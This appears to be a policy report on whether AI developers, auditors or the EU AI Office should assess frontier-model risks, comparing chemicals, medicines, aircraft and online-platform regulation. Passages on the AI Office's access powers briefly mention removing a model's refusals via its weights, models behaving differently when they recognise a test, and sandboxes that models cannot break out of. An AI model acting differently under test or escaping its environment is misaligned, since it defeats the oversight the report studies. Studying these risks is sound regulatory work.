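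The number of unfinished assessments would also grow. If ten developers each released a major model every 110 days, a public body would have to do about 33 assessments a year. It would have four or five in progress at any time if each took seven weeks, or 16 or 17 if each took six months, which would require far more staff. Europeans would have to wait for useful models, including ones that could help hospitals find flaws in their networks.

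The AI Office quickly sent the first requests for information that Mätzler describes, but sending them takes much less work than assessing a model.

Officials could shorten the wait by starting tests during training, if the developer gave them access. They could also skip the full procedure for models that are no more dangerous than earlier ones, as the Code already lets developers do.

A public body could also focus on things that change more slowly than models. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), and the way a company makes decisions. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around its safeguards. Findings about how a company makes decisions last longest and require the least specialised expertise. A regulator could check every year whether a developer's safety staff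 can stop a release, and leave the developer to test each new model.

Developers hurry partly because they compete with each other, and a waiting period that applied to all of them would not put any developer behind its rivals in the EU. It could still put the EU behind other markets. The need for speed is a strong argument against a long approval procedure for every release, but it does not rule out outside checks that take a few weeks or run alongside the developer's own work.

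### Security

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can run it without the developer's monitoring and may be able to remove its other safeguards. Test material can also be dangerous, especially if it contains expert questions about biological weapons together with the model's best answers. Each additional organisation that holds weights or test material is another target for theft. If each holder independently has a 1 per cent chance of a theft each year, the chance of at least one theft rises from 1 per cent with one holder to almost 5 per cent with five. It would be higher still if the new holders were less secure than the developer.

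Gomez and colleagues describe the same problem for auditors. Technical access allows better audits but increases the risk of leaks. In-house auditors reduce that risk but are less independent. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving each auditor only the level of information they need, limiting how long and how intensively auditors can use their access, or having them work in a "clean room", a controlled environment for handling sensitive material.

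These precautions would let outsiders assess a model without keeping their own copy. The European AI Office is exploring such arrangements through its workshop on embedded evaluations. If anyone can download a model, its weights are not secret, but hazardous test material still needs protection. Because some knowledge about weapons is classified, a state body may sometimes be a safer place for it than a company. Security is a good reason to keep assessors on the developer's premises, but it does not show that they should be its employees.

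### The cost to taxpayers

If a public body assessed models at its own expense, taxpayers, including those who never use the models, would pay for work that developers now fund. The state would also have to hire specialists and obtain computing power, both of which developers already have. Legislators could charge developers a fee instead, but an assessor that relies on fees may be reluctant to lose the companies that pay them.

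Self-assessment also costs taxpayers money. They fund the officials who check developers' reports, and they would probably bear much of the cost if a careless assessment led to an attack on public hospitals. The argument about cost is mainly about who pays, which legislators can decide separately from who does the assessment.

### What industry wanted from the Code

Companies and their associations made several of these arguments while experts were drafting the Code of Practice. Two submissions are in the German parliament's lobby register. Neither names its author, but both defend the interests of model developers.

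*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* objects to a requirement that developers give external evaluators "non-restrictive" access to their models on request, along with time, engineering support and money for computing. It says this goes far beyond current practice, in which selected assessors work under strict security and confidentiality rules. It prefers looser forms of scrutiny after release, such as independent research and rewards for people who report flaws. It also opposes compulsory reports every six months, arguing that they would take engineers away from safety work. The final Code largely kept the reports for the most capable models.

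*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* calls for external assessment to be optional. It argues that the AI Act "allows for either internal or external testing". The Act does not specify who must carry out the evaluations, and recital 114 in its preamble mentions both kinds of testing, "as appropriate".

This is a defensible reading of the Act, but it is not enough to prove the industry's case. "As appropriate" does not clearly mean that developers may choose whichever they prefer. Recitals help to interpret a law but do not themselves create rights or duties, and the submission on the second draft had itself complained that the drafters treated recitals on copyright as binding. Even if the Act leaves the choice open, legislators could amend it, and a voluntary code can ask for more than the legal minimum.

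*Key Considerations* argues on practical grounds that compulsory external assessment would use up scarce resources for little benefit, because there are few qualified assessors and no agreed way to judge whether their tests are valid. The shortage of assessors is a serious obstacle to transferring the work quickly. But immature testing methods also make the developer's own results less reliable, which is a reason to seek a second opinion.

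The submission would encourage external assessment before release only if the model posed additional risks, the developer lacked the expertise to assess them, and the developer could find a qualified assessor. A large company with a good testing team would therefore never need an outside assessor, even though it has the same financial interest in release as a company without such a team.

Industry had considerable influence because the Code was voluntary. In March 2025, the law firm Slaughter and May reported that several large developers had said they would not sign the previous draft. Industry bodies still called the external assessments in the third draft "burdensome".

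### Making self-assessment sound

If developers keep the assessment, its quality depends partly on who does it inside the company and whether that person can resist pressure to launch. The four roles in Commitment 8 are meant to help with this. A developer can allocate them in different ways, but the *Code of Practice* (2025) presumes that it has done enough if it follows this pattern:

| Role | Main task | Who holds it |
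|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise the company's management of systemic risk | A committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives such as the heads of research and product |
| Support and monitoring | Conduct risk assessments and monitor how the company manages risk | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development |
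| Assurance | Tell the board whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

Suppose the head of product wants to launch a model next week, but the chief risk officer's tests suggest it could help criminals attack hospitals. The risk officer does not run product development, so a delay does not count as the officer's failure. The board's committee hears about the disagreement, and the head of internal audit can check whether the risk officer had enough time and data. The Code also asks developers to give these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and not to retaliate against employees who report risks to the authorities.

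In October 2026, the European Commission published a report on how developers should interpret Commitment 8. It concentrates on the four roles as the area most in need of clarification. The report analyses the commitment's wording and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and uses the results to set priorities and draw up a detailed checklist. This could also help the AI Office, since a missing risk officer is much easier to detect than a biased judgement about risk.

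Many developers' safety frameworks had major gaps when they were last compared. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail.

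These scores measure what companies had committed to in writing, so a developer would score badly if its good practices were undocumented and could score well while ignoring its own rules. SaferAI, which carried out the study, also acknowledges that scoring involves judgement. Some companies may have improved since the study was published in December 2025. Still, written commitments are much of what a regulator has to rely on when deciding whether to trust a self-assessment, and many were vague. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, without making clear who could order them.

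Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Developers could therefore make their assessments much more credible without waiting for new science. Better internal roles would make it harder for a product manager to overrule an inconvenient finding, though the company would still have an interest in release.

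## How chemicals, medicines, aircraft and online platforms divide the work

Other industries have tried many of the possible arrangements. The EU once made public authorities assess chemicals and then moved the job to manufacturers, the reverse of what critics now propose for AI. Drug companies test their own products, but they need official approval before selling them. In the United States, Boeing employees certified much of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. The largest online platforms in the EU assess their own systemic risks and hire auditors to check their work.

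### Chemicals: from public assessment to company dossiers

Under earlier EU law, companies had to test a chemical before selling it if it was not on the market before 18 September 1981. They could keep selling the roughly 100,000 older substances in the official inventory without new tests. In 1993, the Existing Substances Regulation made public authorities responsible for finding out which of these older substances were dangerous.

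Companies that made or imported large quantities of a chemical had to send the Commission the data they already had, and the authorities used these data to draw up lists of priority substances, according to the environmental policy institute IEEP (2022). For each listed substance, one member state then led the assessment. The European Chemicals Bureau in Ispra, Italy, coordinated the work, according to the British safety regulator HSE's page *Existing Substances Regulation (ESR)*. Companies paid for their data and any further tests, while taxpayers paid for the assessment.

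Progress was slow. About 2,700 substances were on the market in quantities above 1,000 tonnes a year. Concawe (2006), the oil industry's environmental research body, reports that by 2006 the authorities had started work on 141 of them and completed only a fraction of those. At that rate, just starting on all 2,700 would have taken about 250 years.

Concawe's *Developments related to the Existing Substances Regulation* reports several explanations from the debate at the time: the authorities had underestimated the effort, everyone involved lacked resources, the lists did not pick out the substances that most needed attention, and the assessments required too much data. Manufacturers also had little reason to help, because they lost nothing if an assessment took ten years. An authority needed grounds for concern before it could demand new tests, and the substance stayed on the market in the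 meantime.

The REACH regulation of 2006 reversed this. A company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance a year must now register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply a dossier on its properties and, for larger quantities, its risks. It may not sell the substance without a registration. Companies pay for the tests and a registration fee, ECHA checks some of the dossiers, and national authorities investigate substances that worry them. The Commission and the member states still decide on bans and restrictions. Companies had registered more than 21,000 substances by the last registration deadline for older substances, in 2018.

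Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) and the German Environment Agency spent years checking the dossiers and found many of them poor. Their main study covered 1,814 dossiers that companies had submitted by March 2014 for substances above 1,000 tonnes a year. It looked at eight properties, such as whether a substance can cause mutations and how quickly it breaks down in nature. A follow-up study looked at substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes.

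| Average result per property | Above 1,000 tonnes | 100–1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Met the requirements | 31% | 45% |
| Did not meet them | 32% | 24% |
| Too complex to judge | 37% | 31% |

The figures in the table come from two articles by the Food Packaging Forum, a Swiss foundation. Dossiers did much worse when judged as a whole than when judged one property at a time. The German Environment Ministry's *REACH Compliance* reports that, in an initial screening, only one dossier met the requirements for every property, and 42 per cent could not be classified. Some companies had tested a material that did not match the substance they were registering, or had not followed the official test guidelines. Many had instead used data on similar chemicals, which REACH allows if the company can justify it.

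ECHA's own checks had even worse results. It started 183 in 2016 and asked for more information in 168, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). Assent's *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data* says it did so in 211 of 286 checks in 2018. These rates probably overstate the problem, because ECHA concentrates on the substances that matter most for health and the environment. It originally had to check only 5 per cent of dossiers, but the EU raised that share to 20 per cent in 2020. Most companies supply missing data when ECHA orders them to, according to an ECHA statement reproduced in CIRS's *REACH Data on Chemicals Needs to be Improved*.

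The old chemicals regulation is a serious warning for anyone who wants a public body to assess AI models, but lack of capacity was only one of two causes of its failure. Delay also suited the manufacturers, and legislators could avoid this with AI by making a model's release conditional on a finished assessment. REACH produced far more information by giving companies a reason to hurry, but a company that needs a dossier only to get onto the market may not put much effort into making it a good one. The agency has had to find the gaps after the substances were already on sale.

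### Medicines: company trials and official approval

A medicine's developer designs, runs and pays for the clinical trials, often after asking regulators for advice on the plan. For most new medicines in the EU, the developer then applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Experts from two national agencies lead the assessment, a committee with members from every EU country gives an opinion, and the Commission takes the final decision. The committee has up to 210 days, not counting the time the developer needs to answer questions. Fees from companies supply about nine-tenths of the EMA's budget.

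In 2024 the committee recommended 114 medicines for approval, more than three times the 33 or so assessments a year that ten AI developers might need. A public body can therefore handle that many assessments, at least if it can call on thousands of experts in national agencies, as the EMA does.

Regulators differ in how closely they examine a company's evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) routinely receives the data on each patient and repeats the most important analyses. If a drug looks effective only because the company left out patients who dropped out of the trial, the FDA can repeat the analysis with those patients included. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has mostly relied on the company's own detailed study reports. It can request the underlying data, but for most of its history it has not routinely analysed them. In September 2022 it began a pilot project to analyse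 such data for about ten applications.

Under the Code of Practice, the AI Office is closer to the EMA's traditional position than to the FDA's. It can notice an odd way of marking answers from the few samples that a Model Report must include, but it cannot recalculate a score from them.

Some problems come to light only through on-site inspections. Regulators had for years approved generic medicines based on paperwork from GVK Biosciences, an Indian company that ran studies for the medicines' makers. When French inspectors visited the company in 2014, they found that staff had been manipulating heart recordings for at least five years. The EMA reviewed more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines that relied on the company's studies and recommended suspending about 700 of them, because no other studies supported their approval. It had no evidence that any of them had harmed patients.

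An agency funded by fees might try to please the companies that pay them. Most research on this comes from the United States, where Congress introduced fees for drug reviews in 1992 and researchers could compare drugs from before and after. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2002 that approval had become much faster. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons was 3.10 per cent in the eight years before fees and 3.47 per cent in the eight years after. Withdrawals are so rare that this difference could easily be chance.

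Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a more worrying finding in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. In return for the fees, the FDA had promised to decide most cases within a fixed time. Drugs it approved in the last two months before such a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, the cause may be the rush to meet a deadline, which a publicly funded regulator could also face. Neither study looked at the EMA. Overall, the case that fees corrupt drug approval is plausible but weakly supported.

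### Aircraft: the 737 MAX

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that the aircraft meets the safety rules. The manufacturer designs and tests it. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, and US law has long allowed people in industry to make some of the compliance findings on the agency's behalf.

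At Boeing, the FAA's representatives were the company's own employees. In earlier decades the FAA had appointed such representatives individually, and they reported directly to it. Under the system in place from 2009, Boeing selected and managed them. It also paid them, while the public paid for the FAA's own staff, largely through taxes on air travel. A few dozen FAA employees oversaw about 1,500 people at Boeing.

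The 737 MAX was a new version of an old aircraft. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty reading from one sensor set off MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft for about 20 months.

Several official inquiries examined the FAA's delegation of certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing. Boeing divided the work into plans, and the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 plans to the company. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91.

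In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The inspector general also found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots would need did not. In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from US and foreign authorities, concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate.

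The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published the harshest findings in September 2020. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds if MCAS switched on by mistake. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. It also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the representatives who answered had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

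According to the committee, senior FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists. This is a sign of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the companies it oversees. Capture would be a danger even if the regulator did all the work itself.

Not everyone blamed delegation. A special committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and that the FAA should keep it. This view has some merit. FAA engineers who had never heard about the stronger version of MCAS would not have caught the problem just by doing the review themselves. US air travel had also become extremely safe during decades of delegation.

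Congress kept this system of delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and companies face penalties for pressuring those employees. The FAA may not delegate decisions about critical design features until it has examined the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. In 2019, it had already taken back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX from Boeing, and it returned part of that work only in September 2025.

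AI developers' internal risk officers are rather like the Boeing representatives, except that they do not formally act for a regulator and no authority approves their appointment. A developer may also assess a model carefully and later give it new tools or more freedom to act, much as Boeing strengthened MCAS. The developer is the first to judge whether such a change calls for a new assessment.

### Online platforms: self-assessment with hired auditors

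The Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to the AI Act, because it also requires companies to assess "systemic risks". The largest platforms and search engines must examine the risks from the design, functioning and use of their services, including their algorithms, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them (European Board for Digital Services, *Report on systemic risks and mitigations*, 2026). These risks include illegal content and threats to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children.

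Each company must also undergo an independent audit every year. It selects and pays the auditor itself, according to *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026). The Commission supervises these very large services, and national authorities supervise most of the others, writes the law professor Steve Peers in *Digital Services Act* (2026). The platforms pay the Commission an annual fee for this supervision. They do not need its approval to operate, but it can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

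Outsiders have a stronger position here than under the AI Act. The company has to publish its risk assessment and the audit report, although it can remove confidential parts. Researchers vetted by a national authority can request internal data to study systemic risks. Other researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, have a right to publicly visible data on the service.

According to DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports*, 19 of the 25 services then covered published an assessment between 22 November and 4 December 2024. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) called this first round an important step towards transparency, since major platforms had never before reported on their risks in this way. But it found that the reports fell "far short" of their potential because they gave little information about how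 platform design contributes to harm, or about the data, metrics and methods behind their conclusions. Researchers also lacked access to data, which made the reports hard to check.

*Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA*, from the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds that the reports contained too little detail and were organised too differently for readers to learn much by comparing them. It argues that somebody needs to define good management of each risk. Otherwise, a platform can describe dozens of measures without readers being able to tell whether they are enough.

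The auditors did not make up for these weaknesses. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), which draws mainly on the audits of Facebook and YouTube by the accounting firm EY, makes five criticisms:

- Auditors left out subjects that the Commission was already investigating.
- They failed to set up proper criteria for passing or failing.
- They did little testing of their own.
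- They examined the duty to assess systemic risks only superficially.
- They were reluctant to test the recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, or to give an opinion on them.

Methods and technical depth also varied widely between audits. Auditors are used to checking whether a company has followed a procedure, and that kind of check does not suit a recommender system that behaves differently for every user. The same firms would find a general-purpose AI model even harder to audit.

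Even so, an auditor chosen by a company may find against it. Pornhub has refused to introduce site-wide age checks, arguing that they would drive users to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and rated the site non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. The audit did not change Pornhub's policy. An auditor can only report a failure, and the Commission has to act on it.

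Scott and Jahangir's review also suggests how guidance can improve self-assessment. In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on protecting children online, and most companies now measure their own procedures against them. This makes it easier to compare how platforms protect children, though a company that claims to follow the guidelines may still do so badly.

Companies can also present a risk as if it came from somewhere else. The social network X is under investigation over non-consensual sexual images that Grok produced. In its 2026 assessment, X acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but according to Scott and Jahangir it mostly discussed images that people had made with other companies' tools. The civil society organisations Liberties and EPD apply four benchmarks to the second round of reports, one of which is whether a platform treats risk as a product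 of its own structure or merely of misuse by others.

Public bodies have also struggled with this material. The national regulators and the Commission sit on the European Board for Digital Services, which must publish a yearly overview of the most important risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first overview as largely a compilation of what others had reported. Readers often cannot tell which source supports which claim. Compiling two dozen self-assessments evidently does not produce an independent view of the risk.

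The Commission has used its powers, but slowly. The duties first applied in August 2023, and within months it opened proceedings against X, followed by TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these led to a fine in the first year (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It issued its first fine in December 2025, charging X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. It has since fined AliExpress €550 million in a case about illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products.

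Both laws also face a legal objection. In *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, Palumbo points out that both have private companies assess and reduce risks to public interests, and that only the Commission supervises them. Deciding how to weigh free expression against the protection of children, for example, is a political choice. EU case law since the 1950s has limited how far the institutions may delegate such choices, and Palumbo argues that these limits call into question the way both laws delegate political discretion.

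### ChatGPT under both laws

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Its search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold of 45 million (Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service subject to the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which OpenAI must follow from January 2027 (Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). OpenAI will then have to assess the systemic risks of the service under the DSA and those of the models behind it under the AI Act.

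Under the AI Act, OpenAI tests what a model can do, mostly before release and with an emphasis on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. Under the DSA, it has to examine how people use ChatGPT and how it affects them, at least once a year and before it introduces features that could change the risks significantly. One such feature is advertising, which OpenAI recently began to allow in ChatGPT in Europe.

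A teenager might talk to the chatbot every night and become emotionally dependent on it. A test before release might show that the model flatters unhappy users, but only data from the service could show how many teenagers use it this way and whether a new safeguard helps them. Google has already added unhealthy relationships with chatbots to the risks in its DSA assessments.

In 2026, Böswald proposed connecting ChatGPT's assessments under the AI Act and the DSA. Data on how people use ChatGPT would make the risk modelling under the AI Act more realistic, and the DSA auditor could use the results of model evaluations to decide where to look. OpenAI could also avoid describing the same safeguards twice.

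Under current law, meeting the DSA's duties can count towards meeting those of the AI Act, but not the reverse. If a company builds a model into a service covered by the DSA and meets its systemic-risk duties there, the AI Act presumes that it has also met the corresponding duties for the model, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover (Calvet-Bademunt and Barata (2024), in *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act*). This exception matters a great deal for ChatGPT, because a DSA assessment is unlikely to establish whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, and because OpenAI's models are also available outside ChatGPT.

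MediaLaws' *Two pillars, one ecosystem* notes that assessments under the two laws follow different methods, so it is uncertain how far one can substitute for the other. DSA assessments of AI services are also new. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* observes that these services change quickly through model updates and new features, and that companies have little guidance on how to assess them. Merging the two assessments would be premature and could let a superficial report under one law satisfy the other. Sharing evidence between them is much less risky.

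### Comparing the four with AI

| | Who produces the evidence | Who checks it | Who decides | Who pays | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals before REACH | Companies supply data, and national authorities write the assessment | Other member states and the Commission | EU institutions | Mostly taxpayers for the assessment, companies for tests | Authorities finished very few assessments |
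| Chemicals under REACH | Companies | ECHA, for a sample of dossiers | The company may sell once it has registered; the EU can restrict or ban | Companies | Many dossiers lack required data |
| Medicines in the EU | Companies | EMA and national experts | The Commission, before sale | Companies, including most of the EMA's budget | The EMA rarely reanalyses raw data |
| Aircraft in the US | Manufacturer | FAA and the manufacturer's own employees | FAA, before use | Manufacturer and the public | The FAA did not know about a critical change |
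| Very large platforms | Platform | Hired auditors, the Commission and researchers | The platform; the Commission can order changes and fine it | Platforms | Vague assessments and shallow audits |
| General-purpose AI | Developer | AI Office and external evaluators | Developer; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | Developers, with taxpayers funding the AI Office | Too early to tell |

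In all four sectors, the company supplies at least part of the evidence. The sectors differ more in how much the checker can see and in whether the company must wait for the result before releasing the product. Medicines have the strictest requirements on both, and are also the strongest example of large numbers of outsiders judging company evidence.

Regulators of medicines, chemicals and aircraft can rely on settled methods, which AI assessors mostly lack. Toxicology tests have official guidelines, so a toxicologist can tell when a company has ignored them. Aviation rules limit the probability of a catastrophic failure to about one in a billion hours of flight. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for an AI model that might help with a cyberattack. Even with established methods, the German reviewers could not reach a verdict on about a third of the information they checked. An AI assessor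 working from a written report should expect to be unsure at least as often, and would need access to the model to settle the doubtful cases.

AI models also change faster than medicines. A medicine's active ingredient is the same ten years after approval, so a single thorough assessment is worth the 210 days it takes. An AI developer may replace its leading model within four months and alter the safeguards around it every week. Online platforms have the same problem, because their services have already changed by the time anyone reads the yearly audits.

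An AI regulator could study every leading developer closely and compare them, at least while the threshold covers only a few, whereas ECHA has to choose which of thousands of dossiers to examine. But the FAA also had very few large manufacturers to oversee, and it came to depend on Boeing for knowledge about Boeing's aircraft. Most people who know how to test the most advanced AI models have worked for one of a handful of companies, or may want to.

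## Giving the assessment to the EU AI Office

The AI Office is the most obvious candidate to take over the assessment. It already receives developers' Model Reports and, since August 2026, has been able to demand access to their models. But it has these powers to check developers' work in particular cases. It does not have to assess every model, and developers do not need its approval to release one.

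### From a request for information to a fine

Suppose a developer reports that its new model poses only a "moderate" risk of cyberattacks on hospitals, and the AI Office suspects the risk is higher. The Office would investigate, and the Commission would take the formal decisions.

The Office would normally start by requesting documents and other information under Article 91. It might ask for the full results of the developer's hacking tests and why the developer ended them when it did. A developer that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine, according to Christoph.

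If the answers leave doubts, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, but it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before asking for access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards. Its own staff can then test the model, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so.

If the tests show that the developer has broken the rules or that the risk is serious, the Commission can use Article 93 to require the developer to comply, to add safeguards or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can also offer a commitment, such as letting only verified security professionals use the model for hacking. The Commission can make it binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often promise changes to end an investigation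 without a finding against them. He warns that if the Commission accepts vague assurances, developers will conclude that it wants to avoid confrontation.

Finally, the Commission can impose a fine under Article 101. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules or obstructing an investigation, but not merely for releasing a model that turns out to be dangerous.

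Even large fines may not deter a developer that expects to escape them. In the earlier invented example, a developer gained €250 million by releasing a model three months too soon. If its turnover were €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. Assuming the early release broke the rules, the fine would make it unprofitable only if the chance of paying the full amount was above about 42 per cent.

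### What the Office may do and what it must do

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model for either of two purposes:

- to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel.

For a compliance check, the Office therefore has to ask for information first. The second purpose gives it much more freedom, because the words "in particular" mean that it needs neither an alert nor a suspicion that the developer has broken a rule. With enough staff, it could probably evaluate every leading model on this basis, as long as it gave proper reasons for each access request.

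However, the Office does not have to evaluate a model, even after an alert from the panel. During an evaluation, the developer can normally keep selling the model and must still carry out its own assessment under Article 55.

Full public assessment would therefore require changes to the AI Act itself:

| Change | Where legislators would have to make it |
|---|---|
| Make the AI Office responsible for assessing systemic risk, instead of the developer | Article 55 |
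| Require the Office to evaluate every model with systemic risk | Article 92 |
| Allow a release only after a satisfactory result | Article 93 or a new article on approval |
| Fine developers that release a model without approval | Article 101 |
| Cover models that are still in training or testing | Articles 2 and 3 |

Legislators could make some of these changes without the others. If they amended only Article 92, the Office would have to test every model, but developers would keep their duties. Removing those duties from Article 55 would be much riskier, because the Commission could no longer fine a developer for a careless assessment.

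Amending the Act need not take many years. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and its changes were part of the Act by late July 2026. But that package gave many companies more time to comply, and they would probably resist a new approval procedure far more.

### Access to the model

Article 92 mentions access to source code and access through an API, an interface that lets other software send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The right-hand column below gives examples of how an assessor could use each kind of access.

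| Access the Commission can demand | Possible use |
|---|---|
| An API with a minimum speed and capacity | Repeat a hacking test thousands of times |
| Model weights | Train the model to stop refusing, and then measure what it can do |
| Source code | Check that a safeguard works as the developer describes |
| The infrastructure that hosts the model | Look for ways to steal the model |
| The ability to inspect and change the system's state during use | Find out whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test |
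| Internal access, including everything employees can use | Examine the company's internal tools |

An assessor with access to a model's weights would not have to guess whether the model could have done a dangerous task it refused. OpenAI had to guess this about GPT-6 Astra.

The Commission can also make a developer switch off logs that would record what the assessors do, as far as necessary to keep an evaluation sound and confidential. A developer that could read the test questions might train its next model to do well on them, and questions about biological weapons may have to stay secret anyway. But logs also help companies detect intruders, so switching them off while outsiders have access to the weights would make a theft harder to notice.

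Each request must fit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission probably could not demand a model's weights to check whether a document was complete. Its decision must specify the technical means, the parts of the model it needs and a deadline. The developer may not impose restrictions that seriously hinder the evaluation. The regulation also allows the Commission to receive information in real time, which could help the Office follow a model between evaluations.

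Under its formal powers, the AI Office could examine a model at least as closely as the FDA examines the data behind a new medicine. But the FDA reviews such data routinely, while the AI Office has to justify each request, and developers may dispute how much access it needs.

### Emergency measures

A dangerous model could do a lot of damage before the Commission finished a full investigation. The Commission can therefore order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if it has made a preliminary finding that the developer has infringed the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

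This power comes closer than any other in current law to letting the Commission stop a release, but it would not work as a general approval procedure. If a developer followed every rule and still built a model that the Commission considered too dangerous, there would be no infringement to justify the order. The Office might also learn of the danger too late, because the full Model Report can arrive after the release.

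A developer might argue in court that the Commission lacks the power to take interim measures. Legislators wrote such measures into the DSA, but the Commission added them for AI models through an implementing regulation, relying mainly on two provisions about evaluations and fines. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, and that the regulation only allows it to act sooner.

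Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can also see the Commission's file. The first fine under the DSA, against X, came about two years after the Commission opened the case. A developer that releases a major model every 110 days would release six more in that time. Interim measures and binding commitments are therefore likely to matter more than fines for any particular model. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

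### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in dealings with the authorities. This fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* of 26 August, in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the Commission had sent its requests for information that week. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), Virkkunen confirmed the requests on 29 August, so the Commission must have sent them earlier.

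The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports. But that number is a poor guide to how many companies had to answer questions about safety. According to Euractiv, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, and put its safety questions to certain developers of the most advanced models. Some developers received none because they had already been in close contact with the Commission. The safety questions covered:

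- how developers protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI
- how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Virkkunen later added that the security questions included whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). All these questions concern how a company works. The Office could learn from the answers that a developer gives external evaluators too little time, for example, but not how dangerous a particular model is.

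These were also the mildest kind of formal request. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine only after that.

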